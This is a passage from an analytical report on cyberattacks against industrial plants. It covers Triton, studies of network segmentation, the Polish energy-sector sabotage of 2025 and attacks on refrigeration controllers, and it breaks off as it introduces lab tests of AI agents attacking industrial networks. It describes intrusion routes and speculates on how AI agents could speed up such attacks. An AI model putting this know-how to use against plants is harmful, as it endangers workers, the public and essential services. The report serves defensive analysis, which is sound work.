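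Petro Rabigh normally kept its office network separate from the workstations that ran the plant, but a poorly configured firewall let the intruders into the corporate computers, and from there they moved into OT. They reached the ordinary control system, from which they could have shut the plant down, according to Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*, which summarises the findings of the security firm FireEye. They then reached an engineering workstation for the SIS. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* describes the SIS as "in some manner integrated" with the control system, so the separation that the reliability calculations depend on was missing.

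Each safety controller also had a physical key switch, and the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in "program" mode. They compromised at least six. After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised operators to take the key out, lock it away, and set an alarm for any controller in program mode.

Investigators discovered the malware because it stopped the plant. In June 2017 a safety controller took part of the complex offline. Specialists from its maker, Schneider Electric, tested the controller, found nothing very unusual and let the plant restart. On the evening of 4 August two emergency shutdown systems tripped, although engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators found Triton, and the plant stayed down for more than a week. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government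 Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) attributes both shutdowns to a fault that the malware caused. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) adds that the controller shut down safely when a check on its own code failed.

The published accounts describe no explosion, gas release or injury, and no attempt to make the process itself dangerous. The indictment alleges that Triton was meant to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal, which would have let the intruders damage the refinery and hurt people nearby. It also alleges that in 2018 the conspirators tried and failed to break into a US company that ran similar refineries.

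Investigators disagree about the June shutdown. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* reports that Schneider Electric attributed it to a mechanical failure. Julian Gutmanis, who responded to the August shutdown, called the June investigation insufficient. In CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), he called it a missed opportunity to find the attackers. The later indictment supports his view.

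The attackers' purpose is less clear. FireEye judged with "moderate confidence" that they accidentally shut down the plant while building the ability to cause physical damage, according to Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia*. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* suggests that they may have been exploring the system for future use. E&E News reported that their ultimate goal remained unknown.

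Early suspicion fell on Iran. In October 2018 FireEye linked the intrusion "with high confidence" to a Moscow research institute, but acknowledged having no specific evidence that the institute had written the malware. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020, as E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* recounts, and prosecutors charged one of its employees. No court has tested the charges against him.

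For AI attacks, the most worrying part of the case is that the attackers' own mistake exposed them, not any barrier. The safety controller helped by going to a safe state when something was wrong with its code, but a protection that depends on attackers' errors gets weaker as they get better at testing their work. Triton also took a lot of effort. It fitted one model of controller running one version of its internal software, and Schneider Electric's head of cybersecurity described its makers as having "unlimited resources". At a second facility, the same group spent almost a year in the networks before reaching the safety workstation, according to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*. AI could plausibly shorten both the preparation and the time spent in the networks, but it would not give attackers a physical key kept in a locked drawer.

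### What skill cannot get past, and what safety systems allow

Some safeguards work the same way against an expert, an amateur and an AI agent. Marszal's list includes relief valves, check valves (which let fluid flow only one way) and mechanical trips that stop a machine when it spins too fast. His later slides, *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, add piping strong enough to withstand more pressure than the pump can produce, which protects the plant without having to act. The key switch and the analogue duplicate also belong in this group if staff use and maintain them properly. These safeguards can still fail by accident, and each covers only the hazard it was built for. IEC asks designers to check, for example, whether the same clogging could block both a relief valve and the SIS's sensors.

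Even a perfect SIS cannot prevent every harm. IEC's *EN 61511-3* (2017) covers the protection of workers, the public and the environment, and can optionally be applied to protecting equipment. If the designers of an SIS considered only people, an attacker could ruin an expensive pump without creating the conditions that trip the system. Lost service is even harder to prevent, because the SIS keeps people safe by stopping the plant. Petro Rabigh lost more than a week of work in an attack that hurt nobody. Under IEC 61511, a process that the SIS has shut down normally stays down until someone resets it, which is sensible after an accident but means that every false trip wastes time. The Idaho method can cover some of these harms, since Freeman and colleagues let an organisation define its worst events by the length of an outage or the cost of the damage.

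## Surveys and audits of how plants are separated

The intruders at Petro Rabigh moved from the corporate network to plant workstations that the company normally kept separate. Inspectors find weak separation of this kind in most of the plants they visit. Consultants from the monitoring vendor Dragos recorded poor segmentation between IT and OT in 81% of the reports they wrote on clients' networks in 2025, according to the company's *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) lists the company's sources as assessments, real incidents, emergency rehearsals and penetration tests, in which testers attack a network with its owner's permission.

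Consultants could record poor segmentation because of a few careless firewall rules, so the 81% figure does not mean that four in five plants have flat networks. The share of reports with a major finding about network architecture, 42%, is a better guide to how many clients had a serious weakness, though architecture covers more than segmentation. Neither figure measures how often an intruder could have reached a PLC.

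The consultants also raised significant concerns about remote access in 49% of reports and found internet-facing systems in 53%. In 73% of all the incidents Dragos has handled, attackers had compromised the logins for a VPN (an encrypted tunnel for remote staff) or for a jump host, the relay computer in a buffer network. This supports NCSC's warning that the relay becomes the main target. Dragos (2026) told manufacturers in a briefing that only half of the organisations it tested noticed any of the testers' activity below the IT/OT boundary.

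### Fifty, twenty-eight, eighty-one

In Dragos's figures, segmentation appears to have improved and then worsened sharply. Its consultants found improper segmentation in 50% of engagements in 2022, according to *Prepare For What's Coming with the 2023 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review*. The company reported 28% for 2023 and 81% for 2025.

Much of the swing probably comes from changes in what Dragos counted. In its press release for 2023, Dragos described the 28% as engagements with improper segmentation or badly configured firewalls, but in its slides for the same year (Dragos 2024) as firewall weaknesses alone. A Dragos consultant said in Plant Services' *Ransomware attacks are on the rise for industry* that the company had dug deeper into its data for the 2023 report than for the previous one. The figures are good evidence that weak segmentation is common among Dragos's clients, but poor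 evidence of whether it is becoming more common.

Two Dragos posts give conflicting accounts of the same year's figure. According to one, consultants found substantial gaps in monitoring in 46% of architecture reviews. According to the other, only 46% of assessments found adequate monitoring. The first is probably right, because the briefing for manufacturers also gives 46% as the share with gaps.

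Forescout, another security vendor, found that only 13% of the OT network segments it analysed were fully isolated, as Kovacs (2026) reported in September in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*. The rest often contained other company equipment, which could be anything from one printer to all of the billing department's computers. The 13% is a share of segments, not of reports, so it cannot be compared with the Dragos percentages.

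Government inspectors have no products to sell, but each of their published cases covers very few sites. CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard searched the network of one critical infrastructure organisation for intruders and found none. They did find insufficient segmentation between IT and OT, and administrator passwords shared across many workstations. The combination is worse than either flaw alone, because an intruder could use a stolen password to cross the weak boundary. The inspectors also found insufficient logging, which makes it harder to be sure that nobody had broken in.

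### What operators report about themselves

SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, surveys industrial security workers every year. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) covers 330 of them. A fifth worked in energy, and more than half worked for organisations headquartered in the United States. Christopher describes the uptake of basic protections for remote access, such as putting it behind a dedicated gateway, as fairly high. But no more than 13% of respondents had fully adopted session recording or live approval of each session, and 31% had no formal central list of their remote access points.

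These answers do not necessarily contradict the Dragos findings. A security manager can truthfully report having a gateway while an inspector finds a second route around it, and an organisation without a list of its entry points is less likely to know about that route.

SANS also asked what respondents had newly deployed or significantly expanded in the past year, and 32% chose zero trust or segmentation projects. This figure covers only recent work, so it doesn't show how many plants have segmented networks. A plant that finished dividing its network in 2019 would not be counted.

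The 2026 survey drew 696 practitioners, and the share reporting an ICS or OT incident rose from 22% to 34%. The sample had more than doubled, so some of the rise may reflect a change in who answered. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) lists ransomware and the compromise of logins shared between IT and OT as the two most common types of incident, at 31% each.

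A properly separated plant should be able to keep working when the office network fails. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that every security leader who answered a question about this expected to keep running, 38% indefinitely with the plant cut off from IT and 62% for a time on manual controls. Practitioners were less confident, with only 15% saying their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours and 40% saying they did not know.

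The two groups answered different questions, since practitioners had to imagine losing central control of the plant and leaders only a compromise of IT. Still, most leaders were counting on manual operation, and only 14% reported routine technical testing. The equivalent at the water works would be a manager who is sure that staff can run the pumps by hand but has never had them try. SANS cautions that its sample of leaders was small.

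### Controllers that answer from the internet

Researchers can also look for missing boundaries from outside by scanning the internet for equipment that responds like an industrial controller. These scans need no volunteers, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers count. The table compares the count in Umbelino's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026), a study by the security ratings company Bitsight, with counts from three other security companies: Forescout's *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* (2026) and a scan by Modat (2026).

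| Source | Period | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbelino | Monthly, 2025 | Addresses responding on 15 industrial protocols | About 180,000 |
| Forescout | January 2024 | Internet-facing OT and ICS devices | Nearly 110,000 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 2024 | OT-related systems visible online | 19.6 million |
| Modat | 20 August 2026 | Services on one family of controllers | 7,435 |

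Palo Alto Networks' total is more than a hundred times Umbelino's, and the difference must come mostly from their definitions. Modat made its count the day after US agencies warned of attacks on that family of controllers. Six of the 7,435 were safety controllers.

Some of the devices scanners find are honeypots, decoy computers that researchers and defenders set up to imitate controllers, attract attackers and record what they do. Umbelino removed the known honeypots but accepts that some remain, since they are designed to look real. A device on a mobile network may also have several addresses in a year, which can inflate a count, so Umbelino reports monthly figures instead of yearly totals.

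Other errors make the count too low, because a scan for industrial protocols can miss the web servers and other ordinary internet services that newer controllers also run. Even a real device may be harmless, or may reject commands from unknown senders. Forescout found that three of the four most common protocols were for building automation, so many of these devices may run heating or lighting rather than a pump or a reactor.

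The trend is somewhat clearer than the total, because each company can repeat its own method. Across the 13 protocols that Umbelino tracked through 2024 and 2025, exposure peaked in January 2025 and then stayed near 170,000 a month, although the earlier trend had suggested it would pass 200,000. Forescout found that exposure fell by 47% in the United States and 45% in Canada over its study period, but rose by 82% in Spain and 58% in Italy. Large reductions are therefore possible, though the world total has stayed high.

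Waizel and Osmani (2026), in *Global Campaign Discovered with Modbus PLCs Targeted and China-Geolocated Infrastructure Observed*, analysed suspicious traffic to exposed equipment, recorded by the security company Cato Networks from September to November 2025. The traffic came from 233 source addresses and targeted 14,426 addresses in 70 countries, with the largest share in the United States. Nearly all of it consisted of requests to read data from controllers, about 235,500 in total. One source sent about 158,100 of these to a single target, perhaps to overload it.

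Attempts to change values were much rarer. All 3,240 came from one address, in a regular pattern that suggests an automated script. Waizel and Osmani could not see inside the controllers, so they do not know whether any value changed or any process was affected. They caution that a source's apparent location does not identify the attacker, who may be working through someone else's computer.

None of this activity required an AI agent. A simple script can find an exposed controller and send it a command, so the boundary at those sites had already failed against much simpler attackers. An agent would make more difference after reaching a controller, by working out which stored value matters to the process. A script that sends the same request everywhere does not attempt this.

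### Does separation change the outcome?

The most direct financial evidence comes from a 2025 Dragos risk report that used a decade of breach and insurance claims data. According to TechIntelPro's summary, *Dragos Report 300B in Global OT Cyber Risk Exposure*, a defensible architecture, which includes segmentation, is associated with 17.09% lower risk, compared with up to 18.5% for incident response planning and 16.47% for network monitoring.

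These associations do not establish causation. A company that maintains its firewalls probably also trains its staff, keeps backups and replaces old equipment, and any of these could account for some of the difference. Claims data are also unlikely to support two decimal places of precision. Even if architecture caused the whole reduction, more than four-fifths of the risk would remain.

According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Securing What's Next* (2025), the same report puts the average worldwide loss at up to $31.1 billion a year and the loss from a once-in-250-years event at $329.5 billion. Indirect effects, such as long shutdowns and disrupted supply chains, account for about 70% of the losses. Segmentation can shorten a shutdown if it lets the plant run without the office network, but it does little for a plant that cannot operate without its ordering system.

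Christopher found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as unregulated sites but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. The required protections may limit damage without keeping attackers out, though regulated companies may also look harder for intruders and so report more minor incidents. The rules also require much besides segmentation.

This comparison also relies on very few cases. If all 330 respondents answered, about 73 had an incident. Christopher reports that 8% of incidents put physical safety or reliability at risk, which would be about six cases. With six cases split between regulated and unregulated sites, one more or fewer can change the ratio a great deal.

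Recovery times are better evidence about monitoring than about separation. Organisations with strong visibility into their OT networks contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across the industry, according to *Industrial Cyber Threats*, a summary of Dragos's findings. Dragos also reports that most of the incidents it handled in 2025 caused an outage of at least a week, but it does not break these down by how well the plants were segmented. A more convincing study would compare similar plants just above and just below the size at which a segmentation rule applies.

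### Who gets counted

Most of these figures come from companies that benefit if operators believe the problem is large. Dragos and Forescout sell monitoring, and Cato sells the kind of filtering that would have blocked the traffic it recorded. Claroty, which sells protection for industrial equipment, sponsored the 2026 SANS survey (Claroty, *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*, 2026), and Dragos (2025) paired the previous year's SANS findings with its own products. These interests are a reason to distrust the exact percentages more than the general finding, which the government inspection also supports.

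Reported incident rates vary with who is surveyed. In Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has* (2026), 58% of 2,000 business and technology leaders reported an attack that affected their operations in the past year. Only 34% of the practitioners SANS surveyed reported any ICS or OT incident, although attacks that affect operations should be less common than incidents overall.

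A security consultancy's clients are not typical plants either, and the direction of the bias is unclear. A company that calls for help after a break-in probably has a weaker network than average, while one that pays for a yearly inspection probably has a stronger one, because it has the money and the interest.

Small utilities are the largest gap in the surveys. The most common job titles in Christopher's sample were ICS security analyst, manager and architect, and a town water works with a handful of staff employs none of these. Among the regulated organisations that reported a possible violation, those with fewer than ten facilities under the rules accounted for nearly 40%. This is weak evidence that smaller operators struggle more, since there may simply be more of them. Internet scans do reach small sites, but Umbelino can usually trace an address only as far as the internet provider.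 A pump on a forgotten cellular modem may therefore be counted under the phone company's name in the scans and be missing from the surveys.

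## Incidents caused by human attackers

A cellular link also let attackers into a Polish heat and power plant in December 2025, where they stopped a steam turbine. Attacks that reach the machinery are still rare enough to examine individually, and people carried out most of the well-documented ones without any reported help from AI. These cases are a baseline for judging AI agents because they show which barriers patient, skilled people got past and which ones held. Two of the cases fit the baseline imperfectly, because a language model probably wrote part of one script in the Polish campaign and much of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants.

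### From Natanz to Lviv

Four earlier attacks crossed into OT and had a physical impact.

| Attack | Barrier that gave way | What limited the harm | Preparation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, late 2000s | Isolation of the plant | Spare machines | Years | Thousands of centrifuges disrupted |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Remote access to the control network | Crews who restored power by hand | At least six months | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
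| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Boundary between office and control networks | Restoration by hand; possibly an error by the attackers | Months | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
| FrostyGoop, Lviv, January 2024 | An internet-facing router, with weak segmentation behind it | Repairs by the heating company | About nine months | More than 600 apartment buildings without heat for about two days |

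Stuxnet is the standard example of an attack on a plant with no outside connection. People carried the worm into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz on removable drives, and its makers had built their knowledge of the plant's process into the code. The worm acted only on controllers whose set-up matched the target machinery, and it showed operators normal readings during the sabotage. SecurityWeek reports that it disrupted thousands of centrifuges and that many people believe the United States and Israel built it together. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

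The Ukrainian attack of 2015 took far less engineering. The attackers got into the office networks of three regional electricity companies through infected email attachments and stole the passwords staff used to log in to the control network remotely. These logins did not require two-factor authentication. On the day of the attack, they took over the operators' screens and used them to switch off the power, which required little knowledge of the process beyond what the screens showed. Crews restored supply by hand at the substations, but the control centres were still not working normally more than two months later.

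A year later attackers cut power to part of Kyiv with malware, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, that could send commands to grid equipment without a person at the controls. The outage was nevertheless shorter and smaller than the earlier one. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers also meant to disable the relays that protect grid equipment, so that operators who hurried to restore power would damage it, but that a mistake in the attackers' code prevented this. If he is right, faulty malware hindered the attackers in Kyiv as it did at Petro Rabigh, where a fault in TRITON exposed the intruders.

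In Lviv, the attackers sent unauthorised commands to heating controllers during sub-zero weather. According to SANS, the system then malfunctioned and gave inaccurate measurements. Dragos, which analysed the malware and named it FrostyGoop, reported that the intruders had probably entered about nine months earlier. They probably did not work on the attack for all of that time, so nine months likely overstates the effort involved. Most figures for preparation time should be read with the same caution, because they usually run from the first trace of an intruder to the day of the damage.

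### Thirty wind and solar farms in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data across Poland's energy sector. CERT Polska, one of the country's national cyber emergency teams, has published two investigations. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from January 2026, covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska blames one group for all of these attacks and compares them to arson, since the attackers demanded no money.

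Each wind or solar farm feeds the grid through an unstaffed substation, which the farm's engineers and the regional grid operator manage remotely. At every affected site, a single device served as both the firewall and the remote-access gateway, and it accepted logins from the internet with only a password. CERT Polska says companies in this industry commonly reuse the same accounts at many sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several.

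Many of the sites had divided their networks into segments, as the standards recommend. This gave little protection because the attackers had taken over the device that separated the segments, and an administrator of that device can change which segments communicate. A network diagram of such a site might show three or four zones with a controlled conduit between each pair, but an intruder had to get past only one barrier.

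The attackers then damaged the controllers that let the grid operator monitor and command the substations. Many of these controllers still had their default passwords. Some could check that new firmware was genuine, but nobody had enabled the feature, and a known flaw might have let the attackers bypass it. The attackers also disabled relays that protect against electrical faults at two sites.

The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. In terms of the five stages, the attackers reached the controllers and broke them without changing the process those controllers supervised. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. Losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day, because together they were too small a part of it.

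A few modest defences worked. Some sites had given the operator-screen computer its own administrator password. The attackers tried and failed to break the password at those sites, and left the computer undamaged. The sabotage was at least partly automated, and if it failed on one device, it did not go on to the remaining devices in that part of the network. A person watching closely could have restarted it, and an AI agent that could work out why a step had failed would probably have carried on by itself.

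The earliest traces of the intruders on the operator-screen computers date from 8 December, three weeks before the sabotage. They may have entered the sites earlier, but most of the logs disappeared when they wiped the firewalls on their way out.

### The large heat and power plant

Suspicious activity in the network of the large plant, which supplies heat to almost half a million customers, began in March 2025, nine months before the attack. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind the spring and winter activity. The intruders obtained accounts that let them move freely through the company's systems, and they looked for computers with "scada" in their names. Elsewhere in the campaign, they used stolen passwords to search companies' email and shared files for material on control systems and plans to modernise OT networks. Assante and Lee had warned ten years earlier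 that office networks hold this sort of information.

On 29 December the attackers released malware that overwrites files beyond recovery. The plant's antivirus software did not recognise it, but a second program, which monitors how software behaves on each computer, had placed decoy files among the real ones and raised an alarm when the malware began to alter them. This program stopped the destruction on more than 100 machines. The attackers returned the same day with a slightly different version, which the program also blocked, and customers did not lose heating.

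A well-configured security product on ordinary computers stopped the attack here, after the attackers had passed the network perimeter and held the most powerful accounts in the company. It is unclear how much damage they could have done to the heating process, since CERT Polska describes them studying the automation systems but aiming the malware at data.

The same group attacked a manufacturing company that day with a different wiping script. A language model probably wrote much of the script. CERT Polska found nonsensical comments in it that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, and a way of overwriting files that looks faster than the obvious method but is considerably slower. The attackers' work at the wind farms and the heat plants shows no comparable sign of AI.

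### The plant behind the private network

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. This case is the most relevant to segmentation because the attackers entered through a network that its users trusted to be separate from the internet.

Grid operators in Poland often communicate with power sites over a section of a mobile phone network reserved for their own equipment. A site's router joins it with a special SIM card. The operators required their traffic with each substation to pass over a simple serial cable, which makes it hard for attackers to get from a hacked site into the operator's own systems. One of the hacked wind farms had complied, but its cellular router also had an ordinary network connection for administration, which the requirement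 did not cover. The attackers reached the router through that connection.

From the router, the attackers could contact every other device on the private network, because the network was configured to let all its devices communicate with each other. One of those devices was a controller at the heat and power plant, which had a built-in modem, a default administrator password, and connections into the plant's control network. CERT Polska believes that no one had documented a real attack through such a network before. It surveyed organisations with similar arrangements and found that the same configuration was widespread in Poland. It believes the configuration is also common abroad.

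The plant's firewall rejected the attackers' password guesses on two days, but the attackers made those guesses from inside the network it was supposed to protect. The firewall could not influence a controller that connected the plant's network to a mobile network.

The attackers began to explore the private network on 18 December and spent the following week studying the plant. They returned early on 29 December, and at about 7:00 they stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment and locked them with new passwords. Staff started repairs at about 7:30, while the intruders were still connected, and restored the equipment by resetting the controllers and loading backup copies of their programs. The backups and the operators' work kept the outage short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

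This attack reached the fourth of the five stages, a physical impact, with limited process knowledge. Stopping a controller also stops the machinery that depends on it, so the attackers did not need to understand the steam process. They evidently learned which controllers mattered, but some of their attempts to reach motor drives failed because their study was incomplete. CERT Polska describes no attempt to run the turbine dangerously. That would have required much more knowledge, and the attackers would have faced the turbine's own protection.

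An AI agent could probably have finished the week of study much faster, but it would have gained little because nobody at the plant noticed the intruders during that week. Contractors were working at the plant when the turbine stopped, so the company blamed them and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks, so it treated the stoppage as a possible attack too. The investigation took more than three months, partly because the attackers had ruined the controller they came in through and the engineers' repairs had erased the logs on the controllers they rescued.

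CERT Polska now advises companies to trust a private mobile network they do not control no more than the internet. It also recommends blocking devices on such networks from contacting each other unless they need to, and including these links in security tests. For the water works, this would mean putting the same firewall between the pump station and its cellular link as between the pump station and the billing office.

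### Three wrecked compressors and malware that deleted itself

In May 2026, an Israeli food producer called out refrigeration engineers because its cold rooms were warming up. The engineers expected a mechanical failure, but someone had reprogrammed the controllers. According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, the intruder had altered the operating settings and safety limits and changed the password on the central controller so that the engineers could not undo the changes.

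Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes an attack on a plant with two refrigeration systems. On the older one, the intruder changed only settings, and engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the intruder also erased the controller's configuration and left valves in positions that wrecked three compressors. The engineers spent days tracing every wire in the electrical panel and defining it again in the controller. They also had to rework the whole system because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. The security firm Profero, which handled the response, blames a group that it believes the Iranian state directs.

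The intruder got into the company's networks with remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update. Cooling Post does not report how long the preparation took. The protective limits did not stop the intruder because they were settings in the same controllers the intruder had taken over. Mechanical relief valves opened and released the refrigerant into the air, but could not save the compressors.

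Help Net Security uses this case to argue, like Assante and Lee, that few attackers have the process knowledge needed to attack plants. The argument is persuasive, but a single case cannot show whether the intruder planned the damage with an engineer's knowledge or was a vandal who got lucky. An intruder who understood the equipment well would presumably have wrecked the older system too, unless its design prevented it.

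The ZionSiphon malware, by contrast, crossed no known boundary and did no known harm. An error in its check for Israeli targets makes it delete itself before doing anything else. The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace concluded the malware was meant to tamper with chlorine and pressure at Israeli water plants. The malware first appeared on 29 June 2025, just after twelve days of war between Israel and Iran.

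Darktrace thought a working version could have caused serious damage. Jimmy Wylie, who led the analysis of TRITON at Dragos, disagreed in Dragos' *ZionSiphon*. He found that fixing the targeting error would expose many others. The malware looks for programs and files that do not exist in any desalination plant, and he concluded that a language model had probably guessed their names. He estimated that a working version would take months of research, and probably a break-in at the intended plant to learn how it runs. Nozomi Networks likewise judged the malware a mock-up or an unfinished experiment by someone with a limited understanding of industrial plants in its own *ZionSiphon*.

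All three companies sell security products, but Wylie's argument is stronger because he points to specific parts of the code that could not work. In ZionSiphon, a model produced plausible details where its user needed true ones. This is much weaker evidence about current AI agents, because an agent inside a plant's network could look up the real names and correct its mistakes, while a person outside who asks a model for a finished weapon gets no such information or corrections.

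### Refrigerators, trains and a burst pipe

Attackers who knew far less than the food plant's intruder have also caused physical harm. On the night of 11 October 2026, refrigerators and freezers began to warm up in roughly 700 French supermarkets, according to *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026). A second wave followed in several other countries on 1 and 2 November. *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (ABC News, 2026) estimates the cost of the spoiled food in the millions. French authorities also confirmed tampering with cold storage at three facilities of the national blood service (DomainTools Investigations, *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage*, 2026).

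The attackers turned on the refrigerators' defrost mode, which warms them slightly. Because manufacturers had built in this function, anyone with access could use it without knowing the process themselves. Officials blamed old controllers connected directly to the internet, some with default passwords and some that no longer received updates. Attackers could exploit these weaknesses without AI. Preparation seems to have taken weeks, since hackers probed the refrigeration systems that long before the attacks, according to Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026).

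The second wave came three weeks after the first and worked in the same way, so many shop owners had been publicly warned but had not acted or could not. A Belgian installer explained that a thorough repair requires a technician to physically modify each unit and update its software (Zorz, 2026, *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*). Faster attackers would have a particular advantage over owners who need months to make such repairs.

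Zorz also reports that, according to a spokesperson for the Swedish chain Ica, the attack affected only a small number of its stores, those with connections outside the company's central network. Stores in one chain have similar freezers and staff, so this is close to the comparison that the insurance figures could not provide. The evidence is one spokesperson's statement, and the chain has an interest in praising its central network, but it suggests that an ordinary managed network was enough to protect most of the stores from an attack that spoiled tons of food elsewhere.

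Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes a student in Taiwan who stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes in April 2026 by sending a false emergency alarm over the railway's radio system. The trains braked as they should, so the safety function itself caused the disruption. The railway had apparently left its radio settings unchanged for 19 years. The report also mentions an attack on a water utility in Køge, Denmark, that burst a main pipe.

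Attackers can also compromise controllers without damaging the process. At US petrol stations, hackers reached fuel tank monitoring systems that had no password and falsified the displayed levels, but did not affect the fuel itself. In spring 2025, attackers tried to disrupt a thermal power plant in Sweden, and the country's civil defence minister said the plant's built-in protection had stopped them.

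### Stopping production from the office

Attackers can halt a plant without reaching any of its controllers. In May 2021, criminals used an old remote-access account protected only by a password to get into the office network of Colonial Pipeline. They encrypted office computers and demanded a ransom. As a precaution, the company shut down its pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, for about five days. The criminals may well never have crossed the boundary between the office network and the pipeline's controls, but managers were not confident enough in that boundary to keep pumping.

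Mackay Sugar, an Australian producer, had a longer disruption in June 2026. Investigators found evidence of an intruder in parts of its IT environment, according to Kaspersky's overview. Milling stopped on 10 June, and many growers were told to stop cutting cane. Two days later the company began crushing some cane under manual control at one mill, but only cane that had already been harvested, because the systems that organise deliveries were still down. All three mills were running again by 26 June.

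In March 2026, ransomware got into the control system of the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota. Staff ran the plant manually for about 16 hours until they had a replacement server, and the city reported that its water stayed safe throughout. The attack went deeper than the one on Mackay Sugar but did less harm. Minot's staff could do the control system's work themselves, while Mackay Sugar could not easily replace the computers that told hundreds of people when and where to deliver cane.

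Attackers can therefore stop production through the office network if that is easier than reaching the controllers. An AI agent that is good at breaking into office networks could cause a shutdown like Mackay's without knowing anything about sugar production.

### Why attackers rarely break machines

Attackers' knowledge of industrial processes explains the severity of these attacks better than it explains their number. Kaspersky researchers quoted by Help Net Security describe many modern attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known pieces of malware that could threaten an industrial control system, according to CyberScoop's *Dragos*. The rare attacks that destroy chosen machinery seem to come from people who understand it. But stopping a controller, defrosting a freezer or braking a train takes almost no such understanding. If a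 lack of knowledge were the only obstacle, attackers would cause stoppages like these far more often than they do.

Many attackers have no reason to damage industrial equipment. Criminals want a payment, and they can usually get one by encrypting office computers, without the trouble and extra police attention that a damaged power station would bring. Motive may matter for governments too. The servers used in the Polish campaign largely match those of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra, which researchers already knew was interested in energy companies and able to attack industrial equipment. Nobody had publicly described the group destroying anything before December 2025. It more likely received new orders that winter than suddenly learned how to stop a controller.

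Kaspersky reports that attacks intended to cause physical damage rose significantly in the second quarter of 2026, according to both researchers' publications and victims' statements. Such a quick rise suggests a change in motive rather than skill, because attackers need years to learn the necessary skills, while a war can give them a motive within a day. AI could in principle have supplied the missing knowledge instead, though ZionSiphon offers little support for that explanation.

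Deterrence is harder to assess, because a deterred attacker leaves no incident to study. US officials say that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China, has gained deep access to American critical infrastructure, but no one has publicly linked it to physical damage there. Fear of retaliation would explain this, but so would a plan to wait for a war or a lack of the knowledge needed to do more. Some attackers do limit themselves. CCDCOE's *Predatory Sparrow operation against Iranian steel maker (2022)* describes an attack on Iranian steel companies by a group that reportedly took care to protect bystanders and warned the emergency services in advance. But deterrence did not stop someone from trying to cut off heat to half a million people in Poland in midwinter.

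Physical damage is also less rare than the public record suggests. Engineers first mistook the attack on the smaller Polish plant for a contractor's error and the one on the Israeli food producer for a mechanical fault. Petro Rabigh restarted its plant in 2017 after a shutdown that prosecutors later blamed on TRITON. Even when people recognise an attack, they can take a long time to disclose it. The Swedish government described the attempt on its power plant about a year afterwards, and Poland's internal security agency waited until May 2026 to name five towns where attackers had breached water treatment facilities in 2025.

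Attacks that cause only short stoppages are probably the easiest to miss, because a plant that restarts within hours has little reason to call in investigators, unlike one whose compressors were destroyed. The public record therefore probably undercounts crude attacks that need little process knowledge, which are also the ones an AI agent could most easily repeat at many sites.

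## Laboratory tests of AI agents on industrial networks and devices

In a laboratory, researchers can record every step an AI agent takes and run it again on the same network to see how often it succeeds, whereas investigators of real attacks often have to work from wiped logs and ruined equipment. Three of the tests published in 2026 concern industrial networks and devices. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran agents through Cooling Tower, a cyber range where the route to a control system starts on office computers. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested agents on imitation electrical substation equipment. Forescout used a model to attack a real PLC. A fourth test, PLCBench, measures effects on a physical process.

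### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower has seven steps. The agent has to complete the early ones, on ordinary IT computers, before it can attack the control system. AISI also has a longer range, The Last Ones, with 32 steps and no industrial part. It imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

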